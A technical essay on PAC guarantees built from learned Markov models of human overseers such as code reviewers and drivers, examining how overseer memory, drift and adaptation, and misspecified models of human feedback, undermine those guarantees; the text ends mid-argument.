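# PAC guarantees from learned models of human overseers, and whether they hold when the overseer is not Markovian

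## What the guarantee says, and three ways an overseer can break it

Automated systems often work under an overseer, a person who can stop them, correct them, take over from them or grade what they did. For example, a passenger may brake a self-driving car, and a programmer may reject a coding agent's proposed changes. The overseer's actions affect the results, so to predict how well the system will perform, engineers need a model of the overseer as well as of the task. They can learn one from records of when the overseer stepped in and after which actions. From this model they can compute how well a given way of acting should do and, with statistics, how far off that figure may be.

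A "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee means that, with high probability, the estimate is close to the truth. The usual proof requires that the overseer's response depend only on the present situation and follow a rule that never changes. This assumption is doubtful for many human overseers, because people tire and form opinions of the systems they supervise.

### A reviewer and an agent

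Suppose a coding agent submits changes to a program one at a time, and a reviewer approves each change or sends it back. Some changes contain a fault, which the reviewer may miss. A later audit identifies the faulty changes, so engineers can count the misses. The reviewer catches 90% of faults when alert and 50% when lax. If the agent submits 1,000 changes and 100 are faulty, about 10 faults get past an alert reviewer and about 50 get past a lax one.

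The standard mathematical setting for such a process is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) defines an MDP by a set of states with a starting state, a set of actions, a transition function P and a reward function R. The state is everything the model records about the present situation, which here means the task in hand and the condition of the program. The action is the change the agent submits. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For example, if the change is faulty and the reviewer is alert, the next state is "sent back" with probability 0.9 and "fault in the program" with probability 0.1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the process got there.

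A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. Its value is the average total reward the agent earns by following it. If the reward is −1 for each fault that enters the program and 0 otherwise, the policy that produced the 1,000 changes has a value of −10 under an alert reviewer and −50 under a lax one.

### What is random and what is fixed

A PAC guarantee contains two small numbers. The accuracy ε is the largest error that the engineers will tolerate, and δ is the risk that they accept of exceeding it. If V is the true value of a policy and V̂ the estimate, the guarantee reads

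Pr( |V̂ − V| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

*Towards Instance-Optimality in Online PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a similar guarantee for choosing a policy. The learning algorithm must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose value is within ε of the best.

The probability in both versions comes from the sampling of the data. Another sample of the reviewer's decisions would have given another estimate, and δ limits the share of samples that would mislead. The reviewer's rule is not random in this sense, and the catch rate is an unknown constant that the engineers are trying to estimate. With 1,000 audited faults, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) places the catch rate within 4.3 percentage points of the observed rate at 95% confidence. With 10,000, the margin falls to 1.4 points. The confidence stays at 95% because the engineers chose it beforehand. *Certifiably Robust Policies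 for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) makes the same point about whole models, where more data tightens the intervals but doesn't change the stated confidence.

Engineers commonly compute such an interval for every unknown transition probability, which turns the MDP into an interval MDP. Under the resulting guarantee, stated in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022), the true MDP lies inside the learned set with at least the chosen probability. The approach remains in use, but *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that even a large sample in which a transition never occurs cannot prove the transition is impossible. For example, a reviewer with no recorded misses on one type of fault may still miss a fault of that type.

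The guarantee assumes that there is one true MDP. In Suilen and colleagues' terms, the uncertainty is static, meaning that the engineers do not know the probability, but it is the same at every visit to the same state and action. Suppose instead that the reviewer was alert for half of the sampled faults and lax for the other half. The observed catch rate is then near 70%, and with 1,000 faults the interval runs from about 66% to 74%. A policy that keeps the reviewer lax throughout will face a catch rate of 50%, far outside that interval. The engineers cannot detect this problem from the interval's width, which depends only on the sample size and δ.

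### Two roles for the overseer

So far the reviewer has been part of the dynamics, because the reviewer's decision helps determine the next state. The reward (one point lost per fault) does not come from the reviewer, and the engineers know it. They need to learn only how likely the reviewer is to intervene in each state after each action.

Several models in the literature have this form. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, study an observer who can end the agent's run, as an uncomfortable passenger might. In the experiments of Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, a supervisor watches a robot collect objects from grocery shelves and can take over with a joystick. The simplest case comes from Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best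 Advice*. Their decision maker follows the algorithm's recommendation with a fixed probability θ and otherwise falls back on established practice, so that the policy in effect is

π_eff = θ π_alg + (1 − θ) π_base.

Finding the best recommendations for such a person reduces to solving an ordinary MDP. But Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that when advice is designed for someone who always follows it, even rare departures from it can produce results arbitrarily worse than both the algorithm's own policy and the old practice.

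An overseer can instead be the source of the reward. Suppose the reviewer grades each change 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the agent's value is its expected total grade. The engineers then have to learn the grading rule. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) considers a trainer of this sort, whose praise and scolding replace a fixed reward function. In other systems the overseer compares two outputs, and engineers fit a reward function to the comparisons.

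A fall in the reviewer's attention lowers the value in the gate model and raises it in the grading model. A faulty change lowers the value by an average of 0.1 points under an alert reviewer and 0.5 under a lax one when the reviewer is a gate, and raises it by the same amounts when the reviewer is the judge. A guarantee in the grading model also covers only the expected grades, not whether high grades mean sound code.

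### Memory, drift and adaptation

An overseer can be inconsistent and still be Markovian. A reviewer who randomly misses one fault in ten satisfies the assumption if the probability of each response is a fixed function of the modelled state and action. The assumption fails if the miss rate changes while the modelled state and action stay the same.

It may move because the reviewer has a memory. After a long run of sound changes the reviewer grows lax, and a caught fault restores attention. More generally, memory means that the response depends on earlier events that the modelled state leaves out. Tennenholtz and colleagues give it a precise form. Each action in each state carries a cost that the agent cannot see, the costs add up over the run, and the observer stops the agent at step h with probability

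ρ(c₁ + … + c_h − b), where ρ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The constant b sets the observer's initial patience. With b = 3, an action of cost 1 at the start of a run gives a 12% chance of a stop, while the same action after three others like it gives a 73% chance. Costs may also be negative, so good conduct can restore some tolerance. Real people also show signs of memory. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) found that supervisors step in when a robot's progress has stalled for some time. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a user recalled that an AI's citation of a non-existent article "snapped me out of it".

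Drift is a change over time in the overseer's response rule that happens regardless of what the policy does. The reviewer becomes laxer month by month because other projects take up more of the day or interest in the job fades, and would do so with a different agent too.

When the reviewer adapts to the agent, replacing the agent changes the response rule itself. A reviewer who is lax because the current policy rarely errs would look harder at the work of a worse one. This is a problem for a learned model, because engineers usually build one to choose a new policy, but their records describe the reviewer's behaviour under the old one. MacGlashan and colleagues saw something similar in the grading role, where people trained a virtual dog whose moves were scripted. On average, people gave the same step positive feedback after bad earlier runs and negative feedback after earlier runs that were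 as good or better.

### How the choice of state matters

Whether a person counts as Markovian depends on what the modeller includes in the state. Fatigue is an example. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, object that earlier methods for dividing cases between an AI system and a human expert treat the expert's accuracy as constant. In their simulations, accuracy is a fixed function of the number of cases the expert has handled during the session. One simulated expert starts at 80%, rises to 95% and then falls towards 50%.

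This expert always has the same accuracy at the same workload. An analyst who leaves workload out of the state will see the error rate change for no apparent reason. Zhang and colleagues add the running count of cases handed to the expert to the state, which makes the process Markovian again. The policy still affects the expert, because each case the system hands over raises the count by one, but the model now includes that count.

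Trust is harder to measure than workload because nobody observes it directly. Mangalindan and colleagues assume that the supervisor's trust is either high or low and changes with the robot's successes and failures. They use the supervisor's behaviour to estimate how trust changes and how likely an intervention is at each level. Dave, Bang and Malikopoulos (2024), in *A Framework for Effective AI Recommendations in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems*, allow for a more general internal state that can combine confidence, openness to advice and the person's reading of the situation. They prove that this state and the system's state together obey the Markov property. The platform that gives the advice cannot observe the internal state, so its problem is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which it must infer the true state from observations.

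When the overseer has memory, a modeller can in principle always restore the Markov property by putting the entire history into the state, as Tennenholtz and colleagues note, but this can require far more data. If the reviewer's attention depends on which of the last 20 changes led to a caught fault, there are 2²⁰ possible histories, or just over a million, and without further structure each needs its own sample. A summary such as accumulated cost avoids this explosion, provided it captures what the overseer responds to. Expanding the state works badly for drift. Adding the date makes the rule formally constant, but dates don't repeat, so the modeller can never collect more data for a past date. For adaptation, the modeller would have to add the policy itself to the state, and records made under one policy would then provide no information about another without some assumption linking the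 two.

If the model omits the overseer's memory, the overseer can also appear to adapt to the policy. For example, a reviewer might be alert if any of the last 20 changes led to a caught fault, and lax otherwise. A careless policy, with faults in 20% of its changes, keeps this reviewer alert nearly all the time, and the long-run catch rate is about 89%. A careful policy, with faults in 0.5% of its changes, leaves the reviewer lax about 95% of the time, and the catch rate is about 52%. The reviewer follows the same rule in both cases, but anyone who compared only the two catch rates would conclude that the reviewer had adopted a new rule for the careful policy.

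Because of this mistake, a model fitted to the careless policy's records predicts that the careful policy will let through 0.6 faults per 1,000 changes, when the true figure is 2.4. The careful policy is still much better than the careless one, which lets through about 23, but a guarantee that put a tight bound around the predicted value would be wrong by a factor of four.

One way to separate the two explanations is to compare the reviewer's responses under both policies after identical recent histories. If the catch rates still differ, memory of those events cannot explain the gap, though a longer memory might. Field records seldom allow such a clean comparison. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that trainers who give less feedback as training goes on may be responding to the learner's improved policy or may be tired. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) face a similar problem in *Habituation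 at the Gate*, where reviewers approve more AI-written code as they gain experience. Earned trust, workload and habit could each explain the increase, and the code may also have improved.

The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one departure may do nothing for another. Discarding old records, for instance, helps against slow drift but not against a reviewer who will respond differently to the next policy. For which of the three departures does some guarantee on a policy's value still hold, and how much more data, what extra assumptions or how much wider a bound does it require?

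## How the guarantee is proved for a Markovian overseer

A Markovian overseer responds to each modelled situation with fixed probabilities, so learning to model the overseer is like learning the biases of a set of coins. Engineers estimate each probability from counts and put a confidence interval around it. They then compute the lowest value a policy could have if every true probability lay inside its interval. The Markov assumption allows them to apply these standard statistical methods to a person.

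### From counts to intervals

The engineers start with a log of the reviewer's decisions. For each state s and action a, they count n, the number of times the agent took a in s, and k, the number of those times that s′ came next. They estimate P(s, a, s′) as k/n. For example, if the reviewer sent back 900 of 1,000 faulty changes, the estimated catch rate is 90%.

Hoeffding's inequality limits the error. If n draws are independent and come from one fixed distribution, the observed frequency differs from the true probability by more than t with probability at most 2e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to an acceptable error rate γ and solving for t gives the half-width of the interval:

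t = √( ln(2/γ) / (2n) ).

For 1,000 faults and γ = 0.05, this is the familiar 4.3 percentage points, and halving it takes four times as much data.

The log is one continuous record rather than 1,000 separate experiments, so independence has to be proved. Suppose each state-action pair has an endless list of outcomes, each drawn beforehand and independently from the pair's transition probabilities. Every time the agent takes action a in state s, the next outcome on that pair's list occurs. If the reviewer is Markovian, this procedure generates logs with the same probabilities as the real process. The outcomes of repeated visits to a pair are therefore independent draws from one distribution, whatever happened between the visits. Both *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* and *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* use the Markov property at this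 step to split recorded runs into independent experiments.

This step requires more of the overseer than any other. Nobody could write the lists in advance for a reviewer whose mood lasts for 100 faults at a time. For that reviewer, 1,000 faults would cover only about ten moods, so the engineers would learn little more about the catch rate than from a sample of n = 10, where the half-width is 43 points.

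Hoeffding's inequality holds for any quantity with fixed limits, so it gives wider intervals than necessary for yes-or-no outcomes. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) compares it with intervals designed for counts of such outcomes. The Clopper–Pearson interval excludes a probability only if, under that probability, the chance of a count at least as high as the observed one, or of one at least as low, would be below γ/2. For 900 catches in 1,000 it runs from 88.0% to 91.8%, less than half the width of Hoeffding's 85.7% to 94.3%. It works best when the true probability is close to 0 or 1. Near one half, the Wilson score interval with a continuity correction, which *Certifiably Robust Policies* uses, is slightly narrower. The proof can't use the better-known Wilson interval without the correction, because that interval reaches its stated confidence only on average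 over the possible probabilities.

### Making all the intervals hold at once

A policy's value depends on all the transition probabilities. Suppose the model has 20 kinds of fault, each with its own catch rate. If each rate's confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one interval misses is 64%.

The union bound solves this problem. The probability that at least one of m events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, so engineers can keep the total risk at or below δ by giving each of the m intervals an error rate of γ = δ/m. The bound holds even if the errors depend on each other, and this step does not use the Markov property.

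Splitting the total risk across more intervals widens each one only slowly, because γ sits inside a logarithm. With 1,000 faults of each kind and a total risk of 5%, the half-width grows from 4.3 points for one interval to 5.8 points for 20 and 7.3 points for 1,000. The main difficulty is that every state-action pair needs its own n samples.

*Certifiably Robust Policies* divides the error rate in this way, equally among all unknown transitions. When an action has only two possible outcomes, Meggendorfer and colleagues use one interval for both, since the two probabilities add up to one. Across state-action pairs, they multiply the probabilities that the intervals are correct instead of adding the error probabilities as the union bound does. This raises the error allowed for each of 20 pairs from 0.0025 to 0.00256. The gain is tiny, and unlike the union bound it requires independent errors,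 which they derive from the Markov model. Larger reductions in sample size come from the narrower intervals and from ignoring transitions that cannot affect the result. Together the changes cut the number of samples by up to two orders of magnitude.

*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* prints this formula incorrectly. It divides the half-width of the interval by the number of transitions, when it should divide the error rate, so the intervals get narrower as the model grows, when they should get wider. With 20 kinds of fault and two outcomes each, the half-width would be about 0.1 points instead of 4.3. An interval that narrow would miss a true catch rate of 90% roughly seven times in eight. The mistake may come from notation, since the paper writes δ for the half-width and many others use it for the error rate. The paper's theorem is standard, and it holds once the engineers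 divide the error rate instead.

### Checking the data more than once

The half-width formula is valid when the engineers choose the sample size in advance. But they often gather some decisions, compute the intervals, and gather more if the intervals are too wide. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) shows that this routine breaks the guarantee if every round uses the full error rate again, because each round is another chance to be wrong. If the rounds never end, the intervals in common use are certain to fail, because the observed frequency keeps fluctuating around the true one and eventually differs from it by more than the half-width.

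Kueffner and colleagues found this flaw in most earlier work that builds interval models in rounds. *Robust Anytime Learning* is open to the same objection because it recomputes its intervals at one fixed error rate and lets the user stop at any time. Someone who checks a reviewer's statistics every Monday and launches a new agent once those statistics look good enough makes the same mistake.

A simple fix is to give the i-th check an error rate of δ/(i(i+1)), so that the rates add up to no more than δ however many checks there are. After a year of weekly checks, the interval is about 1.8 times as wide as it would be for a single check on the same data. The error rates must not fall too fast, though. If the checks are evenly spaced and the engineers halve the error rate at each one, ln(2/γ) grows as fast as n, and the intervals stop narrowing.

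Kueffner and colleagues prefer confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold simultaneously at every sample size with probability at least 1 − δ. They split the total error rate among the state-action pairs and run one sequence for each pair. On average, their tool needed one-fiftieth as many samples as the best earlier tool. Confidence sequences also solve a smaller problem, that the number of visits to a pair in a log is random. The construction still depends on the Markov property, which lets them treat each pair's outcomes separately even though the data come from runs through the whole model.

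### The policy with the best worst case

Together the intervals define an interval MDP, a set of models that contains the true MDP with probability at least 1 − δ. The next step is to find the policy whose worst-case value over this set is highest. Suilen and colleagues describe the problem as a game. The agent picks an action, and an imaginary opponent then picks the probabilities within the intervals that hurt the agent most. A computer solves the game by repeating one update for every state until the values settle:

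V(s) ← maxₐ { R(s, a) + min_P Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′) }.

To find the minimum, the computer gives each possible next state its lowest allowed probability, then hands out what remains, starting with the worst state and filling each to its upper limit before moving to the next. Suppose the probability that a reviewer sends a faulty change back is between 85% and 93%, that they pass it to a colleague between 3% and 10%, and that they let it through between 2% and 8%. The lower limits add up to 90%, which leaves 10 percentage points. Letting the fault through is the worst outcome, so it gets 6 of them and reaches its limit of 8%. The other 4 raise the probability of passing the change to a colleague to 7%, and the probability of sending it back stays at 85%.

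If an agent submits 100 faulty changes to the reviewer who caught 900 of 1,000 faults, about 10 should get through. Under the Hoeffding interval the worst case is 14.3, so the engineers can guarantee a value of at least −14.3 at 95% confidence. The Clopper–Pearson interval raises this bound to −12.0.

If all the true probabilities lie in their intervals, the computed worst case is a valid lower bound for every policy at once, including policies that nobody has run. The engineers can therefore choose the policy after seeing the data, and they can compare millions of policies without lowering the confidence level. This is an advantage of modelling the overseer over applying Hoeffding's inequality to the scores of whole episodes, which needs no such model but covers only the policy under test. The advantage also depends on the Markov assumption, because the reviewer must respond to a given change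 in a given state in the same way under the new policy as under the old one.

The opponent in the game might have to keep the same probabilities throughout or be free to choose new ones at every visit to a state. Suilen and colleagues report that in an interval MDP the worst-case value is the same under both rules. The calculation would therefore still be valid if the catch rate varied within its interval, but the sampling step does not ensure that the rate of an overseer with memory stays within it. In partially observable models, the two rules can give different values.

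All of this concerns a single reviewer. *Certifiably Robust Policies* extends the guarantee to cases where each deployment brings a new environment from the same population, which could be a new reviewer. Most of its experiments used interval MDPs learned for 300 sampled environments and took the policy's lowest guaranteed performance among them. With 99% confidence, the chance that the policy would perform below that level in a further environment was at most 2.7%. The actual rate was between 0.2% and 0.5%. The environments were standard simulated benchmarks, such as a drone flight and a betting game, and all were Markovian.

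### When an interval includes zero

Some requirements are not sums of rewards. For example, engineers may want to know the probability that a fault the agent keeps resubmitting will eventually be caught. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) presents algorithms for checking interval MDPs against such requirements.

The answer can depend on whether the interval for a probability includes zero. If the reviewer has at least a 1% chance of catching the fault on each attempt, repeated attempts will eventually catch it with probability 1, whatever the exact rate. If the interval runs from 0% to 5%, the worst case is a reviewer who never catches it. Bahmani and colleagues prove that when every possible transition has a lower limit above zero, much of the analysis is the same as for an ordinary MDP. Otherwise, the problem becomes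 a game against an opponent who can delete transitions.

They argue that models learned from data meet this condition because every transition that has occurred appears in the model with a positive probability, but this does not cover transitions that have not occurred. *Robust Anytime Learning* and *Certifiably Robust Policies* assume that the engineers know in advance which transitions are possible, and set the lower limit on each one's probability to a small positive number if the data would allow zero. Kueffner and colleagues point out that without knowing the possible transitions, or a minimum probability for them, no finite sample can support a PAC guarantee about whether a run of unlimited length will ever reach its goal. For a human reviewer, the engineers would have to justify the assumption on grounds other than the log.

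Bahmani and colleagues take their intervals from earlier methods and do not themselves specify how to divide the error rate. Their largest model, of a drone, has 14.9 million transitions. If all of them were unknown, dividing a 5% error rate among them would make each Hoeffding interval only 2.3 times as wide as a single interval given the full 5%.

### From errors in the model to errors in value

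The interval MDP gives a guarantee for the data the engineers have. To know beforehand how much data will be enough, they need a formula that converts errors in the transition probabilities into an error in the value.

Suppose the model has N states, a run lasts H steps, the reward at each step is at most Rmax, and each learned transition probability is within α of the true one. The proof replaces the true transition probabilities with the learned ones one time step at a time. Let hᵢ be the model that uses the learned probabilities for the first i steps and the true ones afterwards. Then h₀ is the true model and h_H is the learned one.

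Two neighbouring models, hᵢ and hᵢ₊₁, differ at a single step. At that step there are N possible next states, and the probability of each changes by at most α, so the changes add up to at most Nα. The two models agree on everything before and after, and the total difference in probability over all possible histories is therefore also at most Nα. After H replacements it is at most HNα. Since no history earns more than H·Rmax in total,

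|V − V̂| ≤ H² · N · Rmax · α.

The probability of any history is a product with one factor for each step, whether or not the overseer is Markovian. For a Markovian overseer, each factor depends only on the current state and action, so a finite table of estimates with errors of at most α covers every history that could occur. For an overseer with memory, the engineers would need to know that the estimates were accurate after each possible past.

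The inequality applies to one policy in two models. An engineer who plans with the learned model faces a further gap, since the policy that is best there may not be the best in reality. If V̂ is within ε/2 of V for both policies, the loss is at most ε: the truly best policy can look worse in the learned model by ε/2, and the chosen policy can turn out worse in reality by another ε/2. The condition on the model becomes

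α ≤ ε / (2H² · N · Rmax).

This conversion is very loose. For the reviewer with 1,000 changes, two outcomes at each step and α = 0.043, the inequality allows an error of about 86,000 faults, although there can be at most 1,000. The bound is correct but vacuous, meaning that it rules out no possible error. The direct calculation with the same interval gave an error of 4.3 faults, because it took into account that only 100 changes were faulty and that one missed fault does not affect the next.

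### A learned model of a driver

*POMDP Model Learning for Human Robot Collaboration* (Zheng, Wu and Lin, 2018) applies this argument to a person. In its example, a car gives advice, instructions or warnings to a driver on a five-lane road. The driver has the same mathematical role as a reviewer who acts as a gate. The model is a POMDP because the car cannot directly observe whether the driver is about to turn or answer the phone.

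The researchers recorded movements in a driving simulator, with motion-capture markers on the driver's hands and the steering wheel. They ran four recordings of about 14,000 points each through an algorithm that identifies recurring patterns of movement without being given the number of patterns in advance. It found six, which became the driver's possible states. A human supervisor then gives each state a meaning, such as turning left.

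For the transition probabilities, Zheng and colleagues use counts as described above, with a Chernoff bound in place of Hoeffding's inequality:

Pr( |k/n − P| ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − 2e^(−α²n/2).

This bound requires 73,777 samples for one state-action pair to estimate a probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, which has 2α²n in the exponent, would require 18,445.

Their main theorem is the planning result above, with the same condition on α, but they do not work out what that condition requires. For a short task of H = 10 steps with N = 6 states, a maximum reward of 1 per step and a tolerated loss of ε = 0.1 (1% of the highest possible total reward), α may be at most 0.1/1,200, or about 0.00008. By the Chernoff bound, the car then needs about 1.06 billion samples for every state-action pair.

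A tighter proof lowers this figure to about 13 million samples per pair. Hoeffding's inequality reduces it by a factor of four. It falls by another factor of about 20 if rewards lie between 0 and Rmax and the proof bounds the error from each replaced step using only the rewards still to come, and counts probability that moves from one state to another once instead of twice. However, the full state in the driving example also includes the lane and whether other vehicles are nearby. With five lanes and two traffic conditions, N is 60, and the theorem's requirement rises a hundredfold.

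The four recordings contain about 56,000 points, too few to meet the ±0.01 requirement for even a single pair. The model also needs the probabilities that follow each of the car's actions, but Zheng and colleagues don't describe any advice or warnings in the recordings. For their numerical check, they assumed a set of transition probabilities for one state and drew 73,777 samples from it by computer. The largest error was 0.0023, within the permitted 0.01. The check illustrates the bound for independent draws from a fixed distribution, where it is already proved, but provides no evidence about drivers.

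The proof also has gaps when the subject is a real person, one of which is easy to close. Zheng and colleagues apply the 95% confidence to each probability separately and then claim it for the whole model. With six states there are 36 probabilities for each action, and a union bound over 36 error rates of 5% gives no guarantee. Dividing the 5% among the 36 probabilities would fix this, but would roughly double the number of samples required at ±0.01, to about 145,000 per pair.

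The theorem requires the observation function, which gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state, to be identical in the learned model and the true one. Zheng and colleagues calculated this function by simulation, with a million draws in their example, but they drew from distributions fitted to the recordings, so more draws cannot correct an error in the fit. They acknowledge that the function should have its own confidence interval and leave that to future work. The step-by-step replacement argument could account for such an error with an additional term.

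The hidden states are a more serious problem. The Chernoff bound applies to transitions between the driver's true states, but the researchers can count only transitions between the states that the algorithm inferred. Suppose a driver has two states and stays in the current one with probability 0.9 at each step, while the algorithm mislabels a random 5% of the steps. With enough data, the interval will narrow around the observed frequency of staying, which approaches 0.824, and exclude the true value of 0.9. The algorithm they used also has a built-in bias toward staying in the same state, which could raise the estimate instead. The width of the interval doesn't reflect either error.

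The theorem also assumes that a true model with these six states exists. This is a form of realizability, the assumption that the true model of the person is among those considered. Zheng and colleagues cite psychological studies to justify a Markovian model but do not test it on their recordings. There is reason to doubt the Markov assumption at the scale of single motion-capture points. A turn of the wheel takes a certain amount of time, so it is more likely to end soon if it began a while ago, whereas a Markov model with one state for "turning left" gives it the same chance of ending at every moment.

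### Models with fewer unknowns

Much less data is needed if the engineers can say in advance that certain probabilities are equal. *Certifiably Robust Policies* pools the counts of transitions that share a probability. If a reviewer catches all 20 kinds of fault at the same rate, 1,000 faults of each kind become 20,000 observations of one rate, and the interval's half-width falls from 5.8 percentage points to 1.0. If the rates differ, the pooled interval will be narrow and will exclude many of the true rates.

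Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model of advice goes further in this direction by describing the response to advice with a single number θ, the probability that the person follows a recommendation instead of the established practice. If the engineers already know the environment and the established practice, and can see whether the person followed each recommendation, they can estimate θ by counting and bound the error with Hoeffding's inequality. An error in θ shifts at most that much probability at each step, however many states there are, so N drops out of the conversion. For the same 10-step task, with the more careful accounting, about 2.2 million recommendations are enough for the whole problem, compared with 13 million samples for each state-action pair in the driver model. The saving comes entirely from the assumption that θ is the same in every state, for every recommendation and under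 every policy.

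## What an accurate model of feedback says about the overseer's goals

The guarantee for a Markovian overseer limits the error in predicting what that person will do. That is enough for engineers when the overseer only decides what to approve and an audit counts the faults. But if the reward comes from the overseer, engineers want to know what the person values, and approvals are only evidence of that.

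Suppose the reviewer approves every sound change, catches 90% of obvious faults and catches 40% of subtle ones. One agent makes obvious faults in 10% of its changes, so out of 100 changes the reviewer approves 91, of which 1 is faulty. A second agent makes subtle faults in 15% of its changes, so out of 100 changes the reviewer approves 94, of which 9 are faulty. A perfect model of the reviewer's approvals would rank the second agent above the first.

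To infer a reviewer's values from their responses, engineers also need a model of how a person with given goals responds. That model can be wrong even if the reviewer has no memory, doesn't drift over time, and has goals that the policy doesn't affect.

### From choices to rewards

The usual assumption is that people are noisily rational, which means that they choose better options more often but not always. In the Boltzmann model, a person chooses option c from a set C with probability

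P(c) = e^(β·r(c)) / Σ e^(β·r(c′)),

where r(c) is the option's reward and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The number β measures reliability. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person almost always chooses the best option. With two options the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B)))).

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how developers of language models use this model to fit reward functions to human comparisons. Suppose the reviewer chooses change A over change B in 731 of 1,000 comparisons. If β = 1, A's fitted reward is 1 point higher than B's. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true probability of choosing A is between 68.8% and 77.4% at 95% confidence, so the gap in reward is between 0.79 and 1.23. If the reviewer chooses A all 1,000 times, the gap is at least 3.1 but has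 no upper limit, because the interval for the probability includes 100%.

Comparisons reveal only the product of β and the difference in reward. The same 731 choices also fit a gap of 0.5 with β = 2. If β is the same for every comparison, this ambiguity only changes the units of reward. But as Liu and colleagues point out, a person may be much more reliable on some subjects than on others. Suppose that fixing a memory leak is worth 1.5 points to the reviewer and tidying the layout is worth 1. The reviewer judges leaks with β = 1 and layout with β = 2, and so prefers the leak-free version 82% of the time and the tidy version 88% of the time. Engineers who assume β = 1 for both will conclude that tidying is worth 2 points, more than fixing the leak. More comparisons of the same two kinds would make them more confident in this mistake, but a direct choice between a tidy program and a leak-free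 one could expose it.

The formula also depends on which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging kept them from noticing the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs will infer that they like flashy packaging and high prices. In one of the paper's simulations, a person considered only routes that ended at a goal, so they demonstrated a long route through lava. The robot assumed the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava, and it learned a badly wrong reward function. When Freedman and colleagues generated the sets of options at random, the median loss was zero for every type of mistake, but a few mistakes caused very large losses.

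Systematic biases cause similar problems. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people who were short-sighted, overoptimistic or biased in other ways. Treating such a person as noisily rational could leave a robot with worse beliefs about the reward than if it had learned nothing from the person. In many cases the robot did much better if it assumed the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength. A bias that the robot models correctly can even help it learn the reward. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four candidate reward functions. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so their driving revealed something about their goals.

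A larger sample doesn't remove this kind of error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) distinguishes independent errors in preference labels, which average out, from a systematic shift, which can persist into the learned reward and the policy trained on it.

### When a small error in behaviour is a large error in reward

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how accurate a model of a person must be for a learner to infer the person's reward from their actions. The learner looks for the reward parameters θ that make the recorded actions most likely. It assumes a rule for how people with each θ behave, but the real person follows a slightly different rule. The paper measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average loss in log-likelihood from predicting the person's actions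 with the assumed probabilities instead of the true ones.

Their first result is negative. For any recorded data with continuous actions, and any limit on the divergence, however small, they construct a person who stays within that limit in every state and for every θ, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. In their example, actions and θ both range from 0 to 1. High actions earn the most reward if θ is near 1, and low actions if θ is near 0. The data consist of a single action at 1, so the learner infers that θ is near 1. But suppose that people with θ near 0 behave as the learner assumes, except that they are about a billion times as likely to choose an action in a tiny interval around 1. They still hardly ever act inside the interval because it is so narrow, but θ near 0 is now the better explanation for an action at 1. Shrinking the interval brings the divergence as close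 to zero as desired, while the error in θ stays near its maximum.

According to the theorem, the squared error is more than half its largest possible value. That constant should be a quarter, because an inferred θ in the middle of its range is never more than half the range from the true value. The qualitative conclusion still holds with the corrected constant.

Hong and colleagues start from the data and design a person to fit them, a construction they call adversarial and unlikely in practice. In a PAC guarantee, the person is fixed first and the data are then drawn at random, and someone whose behaviour is that close to the assumed rule would almost never choose an action inside the tiny interval. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible data set merely because the behaviour model is accurate, but not one that holds with high probability.

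Their second result is positive. It assumes that the behaviour rules are strongly log-concave in θ, so that the log-likelihood of any action curves downward by at least some amount c > 0 as θ varies. The expected squared error in the reward parameters is then at most linear in the divergence:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · KL,

where θ̃ is the inferred value, θ* is the true one, and KL is averaged over the states that the person visits. The published proof slips in its last step, where it averages over the actions of a person with reward θ̃ although the data came from a person with reward θ*. With unlimited data, however, a short argument gives the same bound. The inferred θ̃ maximises the average log-likelihood under the assumed rule, and the curvature means that any value at distance d from it scores at least (c/2)d² lower. The true θ* therefore scores at least that much below the maximum. But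 it can't fall short by more than the KL divergence, because no rule predicts the person's actions better than the true probabilities. So (c/2)d² ≤ KL.

The constant c measures how strongly behaviour depends on the goal. Suppose a reviewer doesn't care which of two changes is safer, but a slight habit leads them to pick the safer one 51% of the time. If the engineers assume β = 1, they infer a preference for safety of only 0.04 points. If they assume β = 0.04, believing the reviewer can barely tell the two changes apart, they infer a preference of a full point from the same choices. The divergence is 0.0002 in both cases, but in the second case, c is about 0.0004, so the theorem allows a squared error of 1.

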